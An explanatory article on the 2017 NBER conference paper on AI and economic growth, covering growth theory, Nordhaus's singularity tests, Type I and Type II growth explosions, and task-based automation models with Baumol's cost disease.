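# Singularity and automation scenarios at the 2017 NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conference

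## The 2017 Toronto conference and the growth theory it used

In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence, in Toronto. On the second morning Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones presented "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They added AI to the standard theory of economic growth and examined whether it could cause a singularity, loosely, a point of runaway growth. The idea came from computer scientists and futurists, and few economists had tried to express it in equations.

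The NBER is a private, nonpartisan nonprofit founded in 1920. It has more than 1,900 affiliated economists, runs about 150 conferences a year and makes no policy recommendations. Its 2017 Toronto conference on AI was unusual because the organizers, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto, wanted a research agenda more than finished research. They explained in their *Introduction* to the proceedings that economists had written little about AI, and that most of this work relied on data about older technologies such as factory robots. In the invitation, they asked people to "imagine back to 1995 when the internet was about to begin transforming industries" and to consider what might have happened if the leading economists had met then to plan their research. They proposed to gather 30 leading economists to plan the next 20 years of work on AI.

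The organizers gave each speaker a topic close to the speaker's own expertise, assigned a discussant to each paper, and left everyone free to speculate. The growth paper's authors wrote that they "speculate" about AI and growth, and that their main goal was to help shape an agenda. They worked out what would follow from various assumptions and made no forecast.

The program, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers over two days, September 13 and 14. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson spoke on why productivity figures looked so weak despite AI's apparent strength. Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek covered income distribution, David Autor covered employment, and other sessions dealt with privacy, trade, market design and competition. Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, sat on a policy panel with Susan Athey and Austan Goolsbee.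 The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla spoke at lunch on the first day, and three AI researchers spoke at dinner that evening: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google, Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon and Apple. The growth session was scheduled for 45 minutes at 10:30 the next morning, with Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia as discussant.

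The NBER posted summaries of eight papers, and only the growth paper's summary used the words "singularities" and "superintelligence". The organizers repeated the conference in Toronto a year later, and the University of Chicago Press published the proceedings of the first one in 2019 as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. In that volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) sorted the papers into four themes: AI as a technology with uses across the economy, its effects on growth, jobs and inequality, its regulation, and its effects on economics as a discipline. The growth paper is chapter 9. Many speakers revised their work between the meeting and the book, so the chapter is a better guide to the models than to what the audience heard.

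### The three authors

Aghion, of the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, was already well known for the theory of growth through creative destruction that he built with Peter Howitt, in which new products and methods keep replacing old ones. In an October 2025 press release, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that the two would share half of that year's Nobel prize in economics for this theory. The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who had spoken in Toronto directly after the growth session. The prize was for earlier work and was unrelated to AI.

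Benjamin Jones is a professor of entrepreneurship and strategy at Northwestern University. Charles (Chad) Jones teaches at Stanford's business school and studies where new ideas come from and how they affect growth. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", his paper with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, was on the program of another NBER meeting, *SI 2017 Economic Growth*, two months before the Toronto conference. The answer to that question matters a good deal for whether AI could make growth explode.

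In February 2023, The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two economists' assessments of the chapter along with a reply from Aghion and the two Joneses. According to The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the three said the chapter's wide scope grew out of the Toronto meeting and the three-way collaboration it started, which they remembered as "Great fun". One of the reviewers, Philip Trammell, thought they had packed too much into the chapter, but he also called it the best economics paper published to date on its subject.

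### Output, capital and growth

To follow the chapter a reader needs a handful of ideas from growth theory, most of them simpler than their names.

Growth here means growth in output per person, which is gross domestic product (GDP) divided by population. Small differences in the rate matter because growth compounds. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in about 35 years, and at 3 percent, in about 23. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, put US output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, after adjusting for inflation. It rose nearly 17-fold, or about 2 percent a year on average. The rate was remarkably steady, averaging 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007.

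A *production function* is an equation for how much an economy can make from what it has. The most common one, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor, and A stands for technology, or the stock of useful ideas. The exponent α (alpha) lies between zero and one and sets how much weight capital has. Suppose it is one third, which is roughly right for the United States. Double the capital, leave the workforce alone, and output rises by only 26 percent. Double the capital again and output rises by another 26 percent, though the second doubling took twice as many new machines as the first. These are diminishing returns, and they set in because the workforce is not growing along with the machines.

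Capital itself comes out of output. People save and invest some fraction s of what they make, while a fraction δ (delta) of existing capital wears out, so

yearly change in K = sY − δK.

Suppose an economy has output of 100 and capital of 300, and each year it invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital. In the first year it adds 20 to its capital and loses 15, a net gain of 5. But capital grows faster than output, so the gain shrinks each year. Once capital reaches four times output, investment only replaces the capital that wears out, and growth stops. However much it saves, such an economy can grow permanently only if A keeps rising.

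When A rises at a steady rate g, capital multiplies the effect. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and the machines raise output further. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate. With a constant workforce, output growth equals g plus α times output growth, so it equals g/(1−α). If α is one third, technology that improves by 1.33 percent a year gives growth of 2 percent. If α were one half, the same technology would give 2.67 percent. The multiplier is stronger when capital can do more of the work, which is one reason economists expect automation to affect growth.

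Between 1948 and 2013, output per hour in American businesses grew 2.5 percent a year, and Jones attributed 2.0 percentage points of that to A. His method counts the extra machines that technology brings about as part of technology's contribution, as in the multiplier above. But A is what remains after he counts everything measurable, so it includes more than ideas in the everyday sense.

### The capital share and the Kaldor facts

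The *capital share* is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the *labor share* is the rest. In the Cobb-Douglas case with competitive markets, the capital share is α, because each machine earns its owner what the last machine adds to output, and these earnings add up to a fraction α of total output.

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed some regularities that he thought any theory of growth should start from. Output per worker and capital per worker both grow at rates that show no trend. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the capital share have no long-run trend themselves. The return multiplied by the ratio gives the share. In postwar American data the return is about 11.1 percent a year and capital is about 2.89 times output, so the capital share is 32 percent and labor gets the other 68 percent. Economists call a path on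 which everything grows at a constant rate in this way *balanced growth*.

*Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) notes that Kaldor offered no data of his own, and compares his list with American and British figures since the Second World War. The list largely matched the data. The exceptions are that growth has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, Britain's capital-to-output ratio has risen, mostly because of house prices, and the American labor share has fallen since 1990. Charles Jones, using somewhat different data, dated the American fall to about 2000 and found that the capital share rose from an average of 34.2 percent in 1948–2000 to 38.7 percent in 2012. He was unsure whether the increase would last.

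Machines have been taking over human work for at least two hundred years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. If automation raises growth and moves income from workers to the owners of machines, then the growth rate and the owners' share of income should have been rising all that time, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. A model in which AI transforms the economy therefore has to explain why both stayed steady through earlier waves of automation.

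The record of steady growth is also limited to about 150 years in rich countries. According to estimates that Jones compiled, income per person in Western Europe and the United States only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries, so growth has sped up enormously over the longer span. Constant growth is a strong regularity of the modern period, but nobody has shown that it is a law.

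### How easily one thing replaces another

The *elasticity of substitution* between two things measures how readily people switch from one to the other when their relative price changes. Rice and pasta probably have an elasticity above one. If the price of pasta halves, many households will eat a lot more pasta and less rice, and may well spend more on pasta than before. A restaurant's stoves and cooks have an elasticity below one. If the price of stoves halves, the owner might buy one or two more, but stoves are no use without cooks, so the restaurant spends less on stoves than before.

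When an input becomes cheaper and more plentiful, its share of spending rises if the elasticity of substitution is above one and falls if it is below one. Suppose the price of one input halves relative to another. With an elasticity of one, buyers use twice as much of it relative to the other, so relative spending doesn't change. With an elasticity of two, they use four times as much, and relative spending doubles. With an elasticity of one half, they use only 41 percent more, and relative spending falls by about 29 percent.

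It also changes how far abundance in one place can carry the whole. Imagine that output depends equally on two tasks, X₁ and X₂, by the formula

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−ρ). A negative ρ gives an elasticity below one, and as ρ approaches zero the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of exactly one. Now hold the second task at 1 and let machines do more and more of the first:

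| Amount of the first task | Output, elasticity 2 (ρ = ½) | Output, elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Output, elasticity ½ (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | about 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 |

In the last column, a millionfold improvement in one task slightly less than doubles output because the other task has not improved. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "weak link" production function and think it the most natural case. The printed chapter has the wrong sign on ρ in the equation that introduces the function, which Charles Jones has corrected in his own annotated copy. As an everyday example, he observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that each of us now has access to 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, but we are not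 100 million times more productive.

Much of the chapter depends on the value of ρ, but nobody knows the right value for an economy in which AI can do most kinds of work.

### Why ideas are different from machines

Kaldor's list focused on physical capital. Nearly fifty years later, in *The New Kaldor Facts*, Charles Jones and Paul Romer drew up a new list that focused on ideas, institutions, population and human capital. The change owed much to an argument Romer made in 1990.

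Economists call a truck rival because while one firm is using it, no other firm can. They call the truck's design nonrival because every factory in the world can use it at once without leaving less of it for the others.

This means a company can double its output of trucks by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical workforce, without inventing the truck again. Doubling capital and labor doubles output even if ideas stay the same, and output more than doubles if ideas also improve. In the Cobb-Douglas equation above, doubling K and L doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Economists call this more-than-proportional gain *increasing returns*. An economy that adds only machines gets diminishing returns instead.

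Growth hasn't exploded already in large part because people find the ideas, and although more output buys more machines, it does not directly increase the number of researchers per head of population. In July 2017, Jones and his coauthors were asking whether research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If it does, it may take a growing number of researchers just to keep growth where it is. Growth theorists describe this with a second equation, the *idea production function*, which gives the rate of new ideas from the inputs to research and the existing ideas.

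### What the chapter set out to ask

To include AI, the chapter divides production into tasks. In *The Growth and Employment Effects of AI*, Aghion (2024) explained at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that a task uses labor until somebody automates it, and capital afterwards. Aghion added that labor is in limited supply while capital is not, because the economy produces it. The chapter treats AI as the latest form of automation, one that may reach work such as legal services, radiology and some laboratory research.

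The same device fits both of the equations that matter for growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a later set of slides, Charles Jones (2025) separates AI's role in making goods from its role in making ideas. If AI automates the making of goods, the questions are what happens to the growth rate and to the shares of income that go to workers and owners of capital, and whether the answer is consistent with the Kaldor facts. If AI automates the making of ideas, capital begins to substitute for researchers, and an economy can keep adding capital but cannot keep adding researchers. Aghion and colleagues asked whether this could bring "massive increases in growth rates, or even a singularity", under what conditions, and whether those conditions are plausible.

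## What economists meant by a singularity

People had been writing about a coming singularity for decades before the Toronto conference. Some expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, while others expected technology or the whole economy to speed up without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) traced the word to a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. In it the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential Singularity" in human history.

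Aghion, Jones and Jones cited five later writers:

- In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and make it the last invention people need ever make.
- In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, calculated that if machines took over the work of improving computers, their capability could become infinite at a finite date.
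- In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.
- In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would transform human life irreversibly around 2045.
- In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, argued that an AI could turn each gain in its own intelligence into further gains, fast enough to leave people far behind, but he gave no date.

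Most of these predictions are about intelligence, not GDP. Kurzweil came closest to an economic forecast. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), he wrote in a 2001 essay that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that the underlying rate would keep accelerating. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years, 2004 and 2021, and ordinary booms and recoveries explain both. In 2024 Kurzweil replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services.

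Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected productivity to grow only a little faster. Nordhaus doubted that both could be true. Some growth models of the 1980s and 1990s allowed growth rates to rise forever, but economists treated this as a curiosity.

### Nordhaus's two routes

Nordhaus circulated the first draft of his paper in September 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021). He defined the singularity as a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which economic growth would rise sharply as improvements cascaded through the economy. He also used the word for the point at which people stop mattering to economic performance, for growth without any upper bound, and for growth above 20 percent a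 year. An economy could meet one of these four definitions without meeting the others.

His main claim was that fast computers alone don't show that a singularity is coming, because people cannot eat electronic output and production needs labor, energy and materials as well as information. It depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. He saw two places where this could happen.

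One possible route to faster growth is consumer demand. Suppose an economy makes only information, which gets cheaper quickly, and handicrafts, which do not. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, spending shifts almost entirely to handicrafts and growth falls toward that sector's slow rate, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If the elasticity is above one, spending shifts almost entirely to information and growth rises toward that sector's fast rate, which Nordhaus called "Baumol's cost euphoria". Growth cannot exceed that rate, so this route cannot produce a singularity.

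Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below one. The shift has slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percent a year. Information goods and services did gain share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent sign that demand for them was elastic.

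The other route to a singularity is through production, where a fixed or slowly growing workforce works with "information capital" that improves at a constant, rapid rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, the capital share rises toward 100 percent, and output comes to depend only on the amount and quality of capital. The economy invests part of its output in more and better capital each year, so growth keeps accelerating even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

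Nordhaus found this surprising, so he simulated it with a constant workforce, capital that improved by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income was falling toward zero.

### The six tests and their results

If an economy is on the second route, signs of it should appear in economic statistics long before growth takes off. Nordhaus looked for six such signs in American data.

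| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and close to 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
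| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960, nearly flat in the latest years | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, strongest in intellectual property; the share of computers fell recently | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad acceleration outside the information industries up to 2014 | Negative |

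The last test looks at productivity in the industries that use computers. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, these industries would be getting more output from what looked like the same inputs. Their measured productivity would have jumped, but it had not. This is a fair answer to the claim that businesses are enjoying a hidden boom. It is a weaker answer to Kurzweil's argument, which is about free services that consumers use directly and that never pass through another industry's accounts.

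Nordhaus worked out how long the trends in the two positive tests would have to continue. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year at about the time the capital share passed 80 percent. If the American capital share rose 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near" and was probably about a century away.

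He admitted that projecting the capital share this way was primitive. The projections assume that machines will replace people over the next century at about the same rate as in the last few decades, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a forecast about AI.

### What later authors did with the tests

Nordhaus changed his list of tests between drafts. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an earlier list that included falling prices for capital goods and faster wage growth. The 2017 revision replaced these with the elasticity and mismeasurement tests. The overall result hardly changed, since *Failed Singularity Model*, a post about the earlier draft on the blog Overcoming Bias, also counted four failures out of six. One participant in the forum discussion considered the results real evidence against a singularity soon, but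 thought Nordhaus had used a small amount of short-run data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives more reason to doubt the model. In its own model, ordinary production generates data, which trains AI. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. Once the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital need not exceed one at any point, so such an economy could fail Nordhaus's first test and still be heading for an explosion. Its workers would also do much worse than those in Nordhaus's model, because their wages stagnate in the long run.

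The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests up to date: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity and mismeasurement tests because nobody produces timely figures for them. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because that ratio might well fall during an explosion, as better machines eventually produce more each. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he counted a better machine as more capital, so his negative result on that test is weak evidence.

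The lab added other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. On July 1, 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Overall, it saw "no decisive evidence". The two rated strong were the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital, much the same quantities that had passed Nordhaus's tests a decade earlier. Growth in output and productivity still showed no break.

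The "strong" rating is generous because the lab compares recent figures with a trend it holds flat after 2010. A series that keeps rising at its old pace can therefore earn the top rating. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, commented in an earlier version that there was still little evidence of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

Nordhaus's estimate also appears outside economics, in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites it as one view among several, alongside economic models in which growth becomes extremely fast.

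### Type I and Type II growth explosions

Aghion and colleagues distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a *Type I* explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Nordhaus did not make this distinction, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out.

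Aghion, Jones and Jones thought Vinge was predicting a Type II explosion, the case that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had studied mathematically. They read Kurzweil's 2045 as the start of a Type I explosion. Nordhaus's production route is also Type I, because growth in his model is finite in every year, however large it gets. Seth Benzell, the second economist to review the chapter for The Unjournal, called its classification of economic singularities the best he had seen.

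A growth rate that doubles every decade is an example of a Type I singularity. Starting from 2 percent a year, it passes 20 percent after about 33 years and reaches 2,048 percent after a century, but output remains finite at every date.

A Type II explosion requires output to double at shorter and shorter intervals. Suppose growth is 2 percent for ten years, 4 percent for the next five, 8 percent for the next two and a half, and so on, with each rate lasting half as long as the one before. If growth compounds continuously, every stage raises output by the same 22 percent. The infinitely many stages take twenty years in total, so output passes every finite level before year 20.

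The two types classify growth paths by their shape, but anyone who cares about the next few decades also needs to know the speed. Growth that rises from 2 percent to 20 percent and stays there is neither type, because the growth rate has stopped rising. Yet it would meet Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold, and incomes would double in less than four years instead of 35. For roughly the first fifty years, people in this economy would be richer than people in the Type I economy whose growth rate doubles every decade. A Type I explosion can also be extremely slow. If the growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each decade forever, it would qualify as Type I, but it would take 1,800 years to get from 2 percent to 20 percent.

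A one-time jump in output is easier to classify in theory than in practice. Suppose AI makes an economy 50 percent more productive over ten years, on top of its usual growth of 2 percent. Growth averages about 6 percent during that decade, then returns to its long-run rate of 2 percent, though output stays higher than it would have been. In the fifth year, an economist looking only at growth figures could not distinguish this from the beginning of an explosion.

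Good's intelligence explosion concerns what machines can do, not how much the economy produces. In the chapter, either kind of explosion can happen without the other. Machines could become vastly more intelligent while output rose only modestly, if production still depended on physical work that they could not speed up. Output could also explode through automation without any machine first redesigning itself.

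### The objection that infinite output is impossible

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so a Type II explosion cannot literally happen. A Type I explosion would also run into physical limits eventually.

Trammell thought this missed the point. He wrote in his review that exponential growth that lasts forever is presumably impossible too, and so is output that stays constant forever. At 2 percent growth a year, output would multiply by 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 9,300 years. Economists still use models of steady growth because they describe the decades economists care about. Trammell argued that the two types are useful in the same way, as a guide to when we should expect AI to speed up growth and how dramatically.

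I think he is right about the infinities, but the comparison with steady growth is imperfect. Steady growth at 2 percent causes no trouble for thousands of years, while a Type II path breaks down before the date when output would become infinite. In the twenty-year example above, output takes about 18 years to double and is still less than ten times its starting level three days before the end. Nobody could build factories fast enough to follow the path through those last three days. The prediction is believable for the earlier stretch, in which growth climbs from 2 percent to 16 percent and is still rising.

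How long an economy could stay on such a path depends on how soon it reaches physical limits. Nordhaus was fairly optimistic. He calculated that the energy needed for a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and he thought that other uses of materials and energy could in principle shrink as fast as production grew. Aghion and colleagues were more doubtful, and counted natural laws among the bottlenecks that could stop an explosion early.

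## Automating the production of goods, and Baumol's cost disease

Aghion, Jones and Jones looked for what might cause explosive growth, starting with the production of ordinary goods and services. They treated AI as the latest form of automation, so they could check their models against the Kaldor facts, which had held through earlier waves of automation.

### Zeira's model

The simplest model they considered comes from Joseph Zeira of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His paper *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (1995), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1998, described new technology as machines that replace workers at the same job. Zeira wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In his model, firms buy the machines only where wages are high enough to make them worthwhile, so small initial differences between countries can grow into large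 ones.

Aghion and colleagues reduced the model to one equation, in which output is a product of many tasks:

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

The exponents measure how important each task is, and they add up to one. Until firms automate a task, each unit of it takes one unit of labor. Afterwards it takes one unit of capital instead. Grouping the tasks by who or what performs them gives

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

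apart from a constant. This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, but now α is the combined weight of all the tasks that machines do.

As before, long-run growth in output per person is g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A and α is the capital share. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year and machines do a third of the work, growth is 2 percent. When machines do two thirds, growth is 4 percent. When they do nine tenths, growth is more than 13 percent and workers receive a tenth of income.

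Machines do far more of the work now than they did in 1900, so these predictions contradict the Kaldor facts. The contradiction arises because the elasticity of substitution in this model is exactly one. A task that gets cheaper keeps the same share of spending, so each newly automated task permanently adds its full share of spending to the capital share.

### New tasks for people

One way to fix the model is to assume that people keep finding new kinds of work. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) assume that research can either find a way to automate an existing task or create a new task that people do better than machines. Automation lowers the labor share and can also lower wages, while new tasks raise both.

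Suppose machines do 40 of an economy's 100 tasks. If firms automate two more and people invent five new ones, machines do 42 tasks out of 105, which is still 40 percent. If new tasks keep pace in this way, the capital share and the growth rate can stay constant no matter how many tasks firms automate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, argued that profits could keep the two kinds of research in step. They explained that automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes labor cheap for what it can do. Inventing new work for people then becomes more profitable, and automating more of the old work becomes less profitable. They added that this force might not be strong enough. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, their model ends with machines doing every task.

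Aghion and colleagues instead kept the list of tasks fixed. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, gives a reason for this choice. If every task is essential, adding one can reduce output, because the new task can hold up all the others. Jones and Tonetti prefer to think of old tasks being done with new procedures. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

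### Baumol's cost disease

The chapter's own solution starts from an idea that William Baumol, an economist at Princeton, published to explain why American cities were always short of money. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), he divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it rises only occasionally. He thought the difference came from the role labor plays. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labor went into it, so its maker is free to cut them. In teaching or live music, the hours are much of what the customer is paying for. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor, and the audience would object to cutting any of it.

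Wages in the two kinds of activity have to rise at about the same rate, or the musicians and teachers would eventually leave for the factories. If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise 2 percent a year, the labor cost of an air conditioner doesn't change, but the labor cost of a concert rises 2 percent a year even though the musicians do nothing differently.

Customers may buy less of what the slow activity produces, so that it shrinks into a luxury or disappears, as Baumol thought had already happened to large, stately houses. If they instead keep buying it in the same proportion to everything else, as they did with education, a growing share of workers must move into the slow activity, and overall growth falls toward zero. If half the workforce starts in each sector and productivity in the fast one rises 2 percent a year, total output at first grows 1 percent a year. After 50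 years, 73 percent of workers are in the slow sector and growth is 0.54 percent. After a century the figures are 88 percent and 0.24 percent.

City governments mostly provide services whose productivity grows slowly, such as schools, so Baumol expected their costs to keep rising however well they were run. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. In its model, public services need more labor than private production does, so they cost more compared with other goods when labor becomes more expensive relative to capital. Firms also save more by automating a task when this happens, so the relative cost of public services is highest when automation saves firms the most.

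Baumol ignored every cost except wages, so his model has no capital share. He also assumed which activities improve quickly without explaining why. Aghion and colleagues suggested that automation could explain it. In their account, farming and manufacturing became more productive, and then shrank as a share of the economy, because they were automated.

### A model with weak links

The chapter's model combines Zeira's tasks with Baumol's effect by changing the elasticity of substitution. Output still depends on many tasks, each using either labor or capital. But ρ is now below zero, so the elasticity is below one and plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

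Let β (beta) be the fraction of tasks that firms have automated. The economy spreads its capital evenly over those tasks, so each gets K/β, and spreads its labor evenly over the rest, so each gets L/(1−β). Output is then

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Collecting the β terms gives the reduced production function, which depends only on total capital, total labor and the extent of automation:

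Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula is easiest to read when ρ is −1, which means an elasticity of one half. If A is 1 and the economy has one unit of labor, output is the harmonic mean of the task amounts, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. Scarce tasks have large reciprocals, so they dominate that average.

With no automation, the economy does one unit of every task and output is 1. Now suppose machines do 90 percent of tasks and capital is unlimited. The automated tasks are so plentiful that their reciprocals add nothing to the average. All the workers move to the remaining tenth of tasks, where each task gets ten times as much labor as before. The average of the reciprocals is therefore one tenth of one tenth, or 0.01, so output cannot exceed 100, however many machines there are.

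An economy with limited capital falls short of this ceiling. The following figures keep automation at 90 percent and add more machines:

| Capital per unit of labor | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 89% |
| 100 | 55 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the economy has a thousand times as much capital as in the first, but capital owners receive less than one percent of income. Machines' work has become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, although they consume far more of it. Nearly all income goes to workers, because they do the tasks that are still scarce. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, recalled once hearing roughly that an economy can always get more machines per person but never more people per person.

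More automation has the opposite effect on the capital share. If capital stays at 100 while β rises from 90 to 95 percent, output goes up from 55 to 87 and the capital share jumps from 45 to 78 percent. Aghion and colleagues described the result as a race. Automating more tasks raises the capital share, while piling up capital on the tasks already automated makes them cheaper and lowers it. In symbols,

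capital share ÷ labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

The first factor grows with automation, while the second shrinks as capital accumulates because ρ is negative. In Zeira's model ρ is zero, so the second factor is always one and does not offset the first.

This offers a different reading of the Kaldor facts. The capital share may have been steady because two large changes roughly canceled out. Farming became highly mechanized, which raised the capital share within farming, but food also became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy.

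### Why automation resembles better workers

Economists often sort technical progress by the input it seems to multiply. *Labor-augmenting* progress has the same effect as adding workers, and *capital-augmenting* progress has the same effect as adding machines. In the chapter's model, automation increases the effective amount of labor and reduces the effective amount of capital, even though it sounds capital-augmenting.

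The production function can be written as Y = A × F(BK, CL), where B multiplies capital and C multiplies labor. When ρ is −1, B equals 1/β² and C equals 1/(1−β)². As automation goes from 50 to 90 percent of tasks, B falls from 4 to about 1.2 and C rises from 4 to 100. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates the existing workers on fewer, so each automated task gets fewer machines and each remaining task gets more workers. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, these changes outweigh the direct benefit of using capital more widely.

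Despite this dilution, automation raises output as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor (K/β > L/(1−β)). In this model, that condition holds exactly when a machine does a unit of work more cheaply than a person.

The result helps reconcile balanced growth with the fact that technical progress consists largely of better machines. In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that balanced growth generally requires technical progress that can be described as purely labor-augmenting. This suggests workers doing their jobs ever faster while their machines never change, a picture that Trammell (2023) called absurd in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*. In the chapter's model, people work no faster, but machines take over so many of their tasks that the economy behaves as if people worked faster. Trammell thought this explanation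 good enough to belong in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory.

### Three simulations

Whether automation or falling prices has the larger effect depends on how fast automation happens. Acemoglu and Restrepo had derived that pace from the decisions of profit-seeking firms. Aghion and colleagues specified it directly, because a derived pace would depend on detailed assumptions about research. They wrote in their October 2017 working paper that they had no "strong priors" about those assumptions. They simulated three cases, all with a fixed workforce.

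In the steady case, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and nothing else about technology changes. If that fraction is 1 percent, firms will have automated half of all tasks after 69 years, 90 percent after 230 and 99 percent after 460, but people will always have some tasks left to do.

In an example with ρ still at −1 and A at 1, the economy saves 20 percent of its output each year and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. Since C equals 1/(1−β)² and the share of tasks not yet automated, 1−β, shrinks by 1 percent a year, effective labor grows by 2 percent a year. Capital and output eventually grow at that rate too, so investment each year must equal 7 percent of capital, with 2 percent for growth and 5 percent to replace what wears out. Since investment is also 20 percent of output, capital settles at 20/7, or about 2.9, times output. As β approaches one,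 the capital share approaches output divided by capital, which is 7/20, or 35 percent.

This economy automates nearly everything, yet growth stays at 2 percent, wages rise by 2 percent a year, and workers still receive 65 percent of income. In his slides, Charles Jones summarized the position of labor as "Vanishing share of tasks, but all else is cheap". Tasks that are already automated keep losing their share of GDP, and newly automated tasks replace them.

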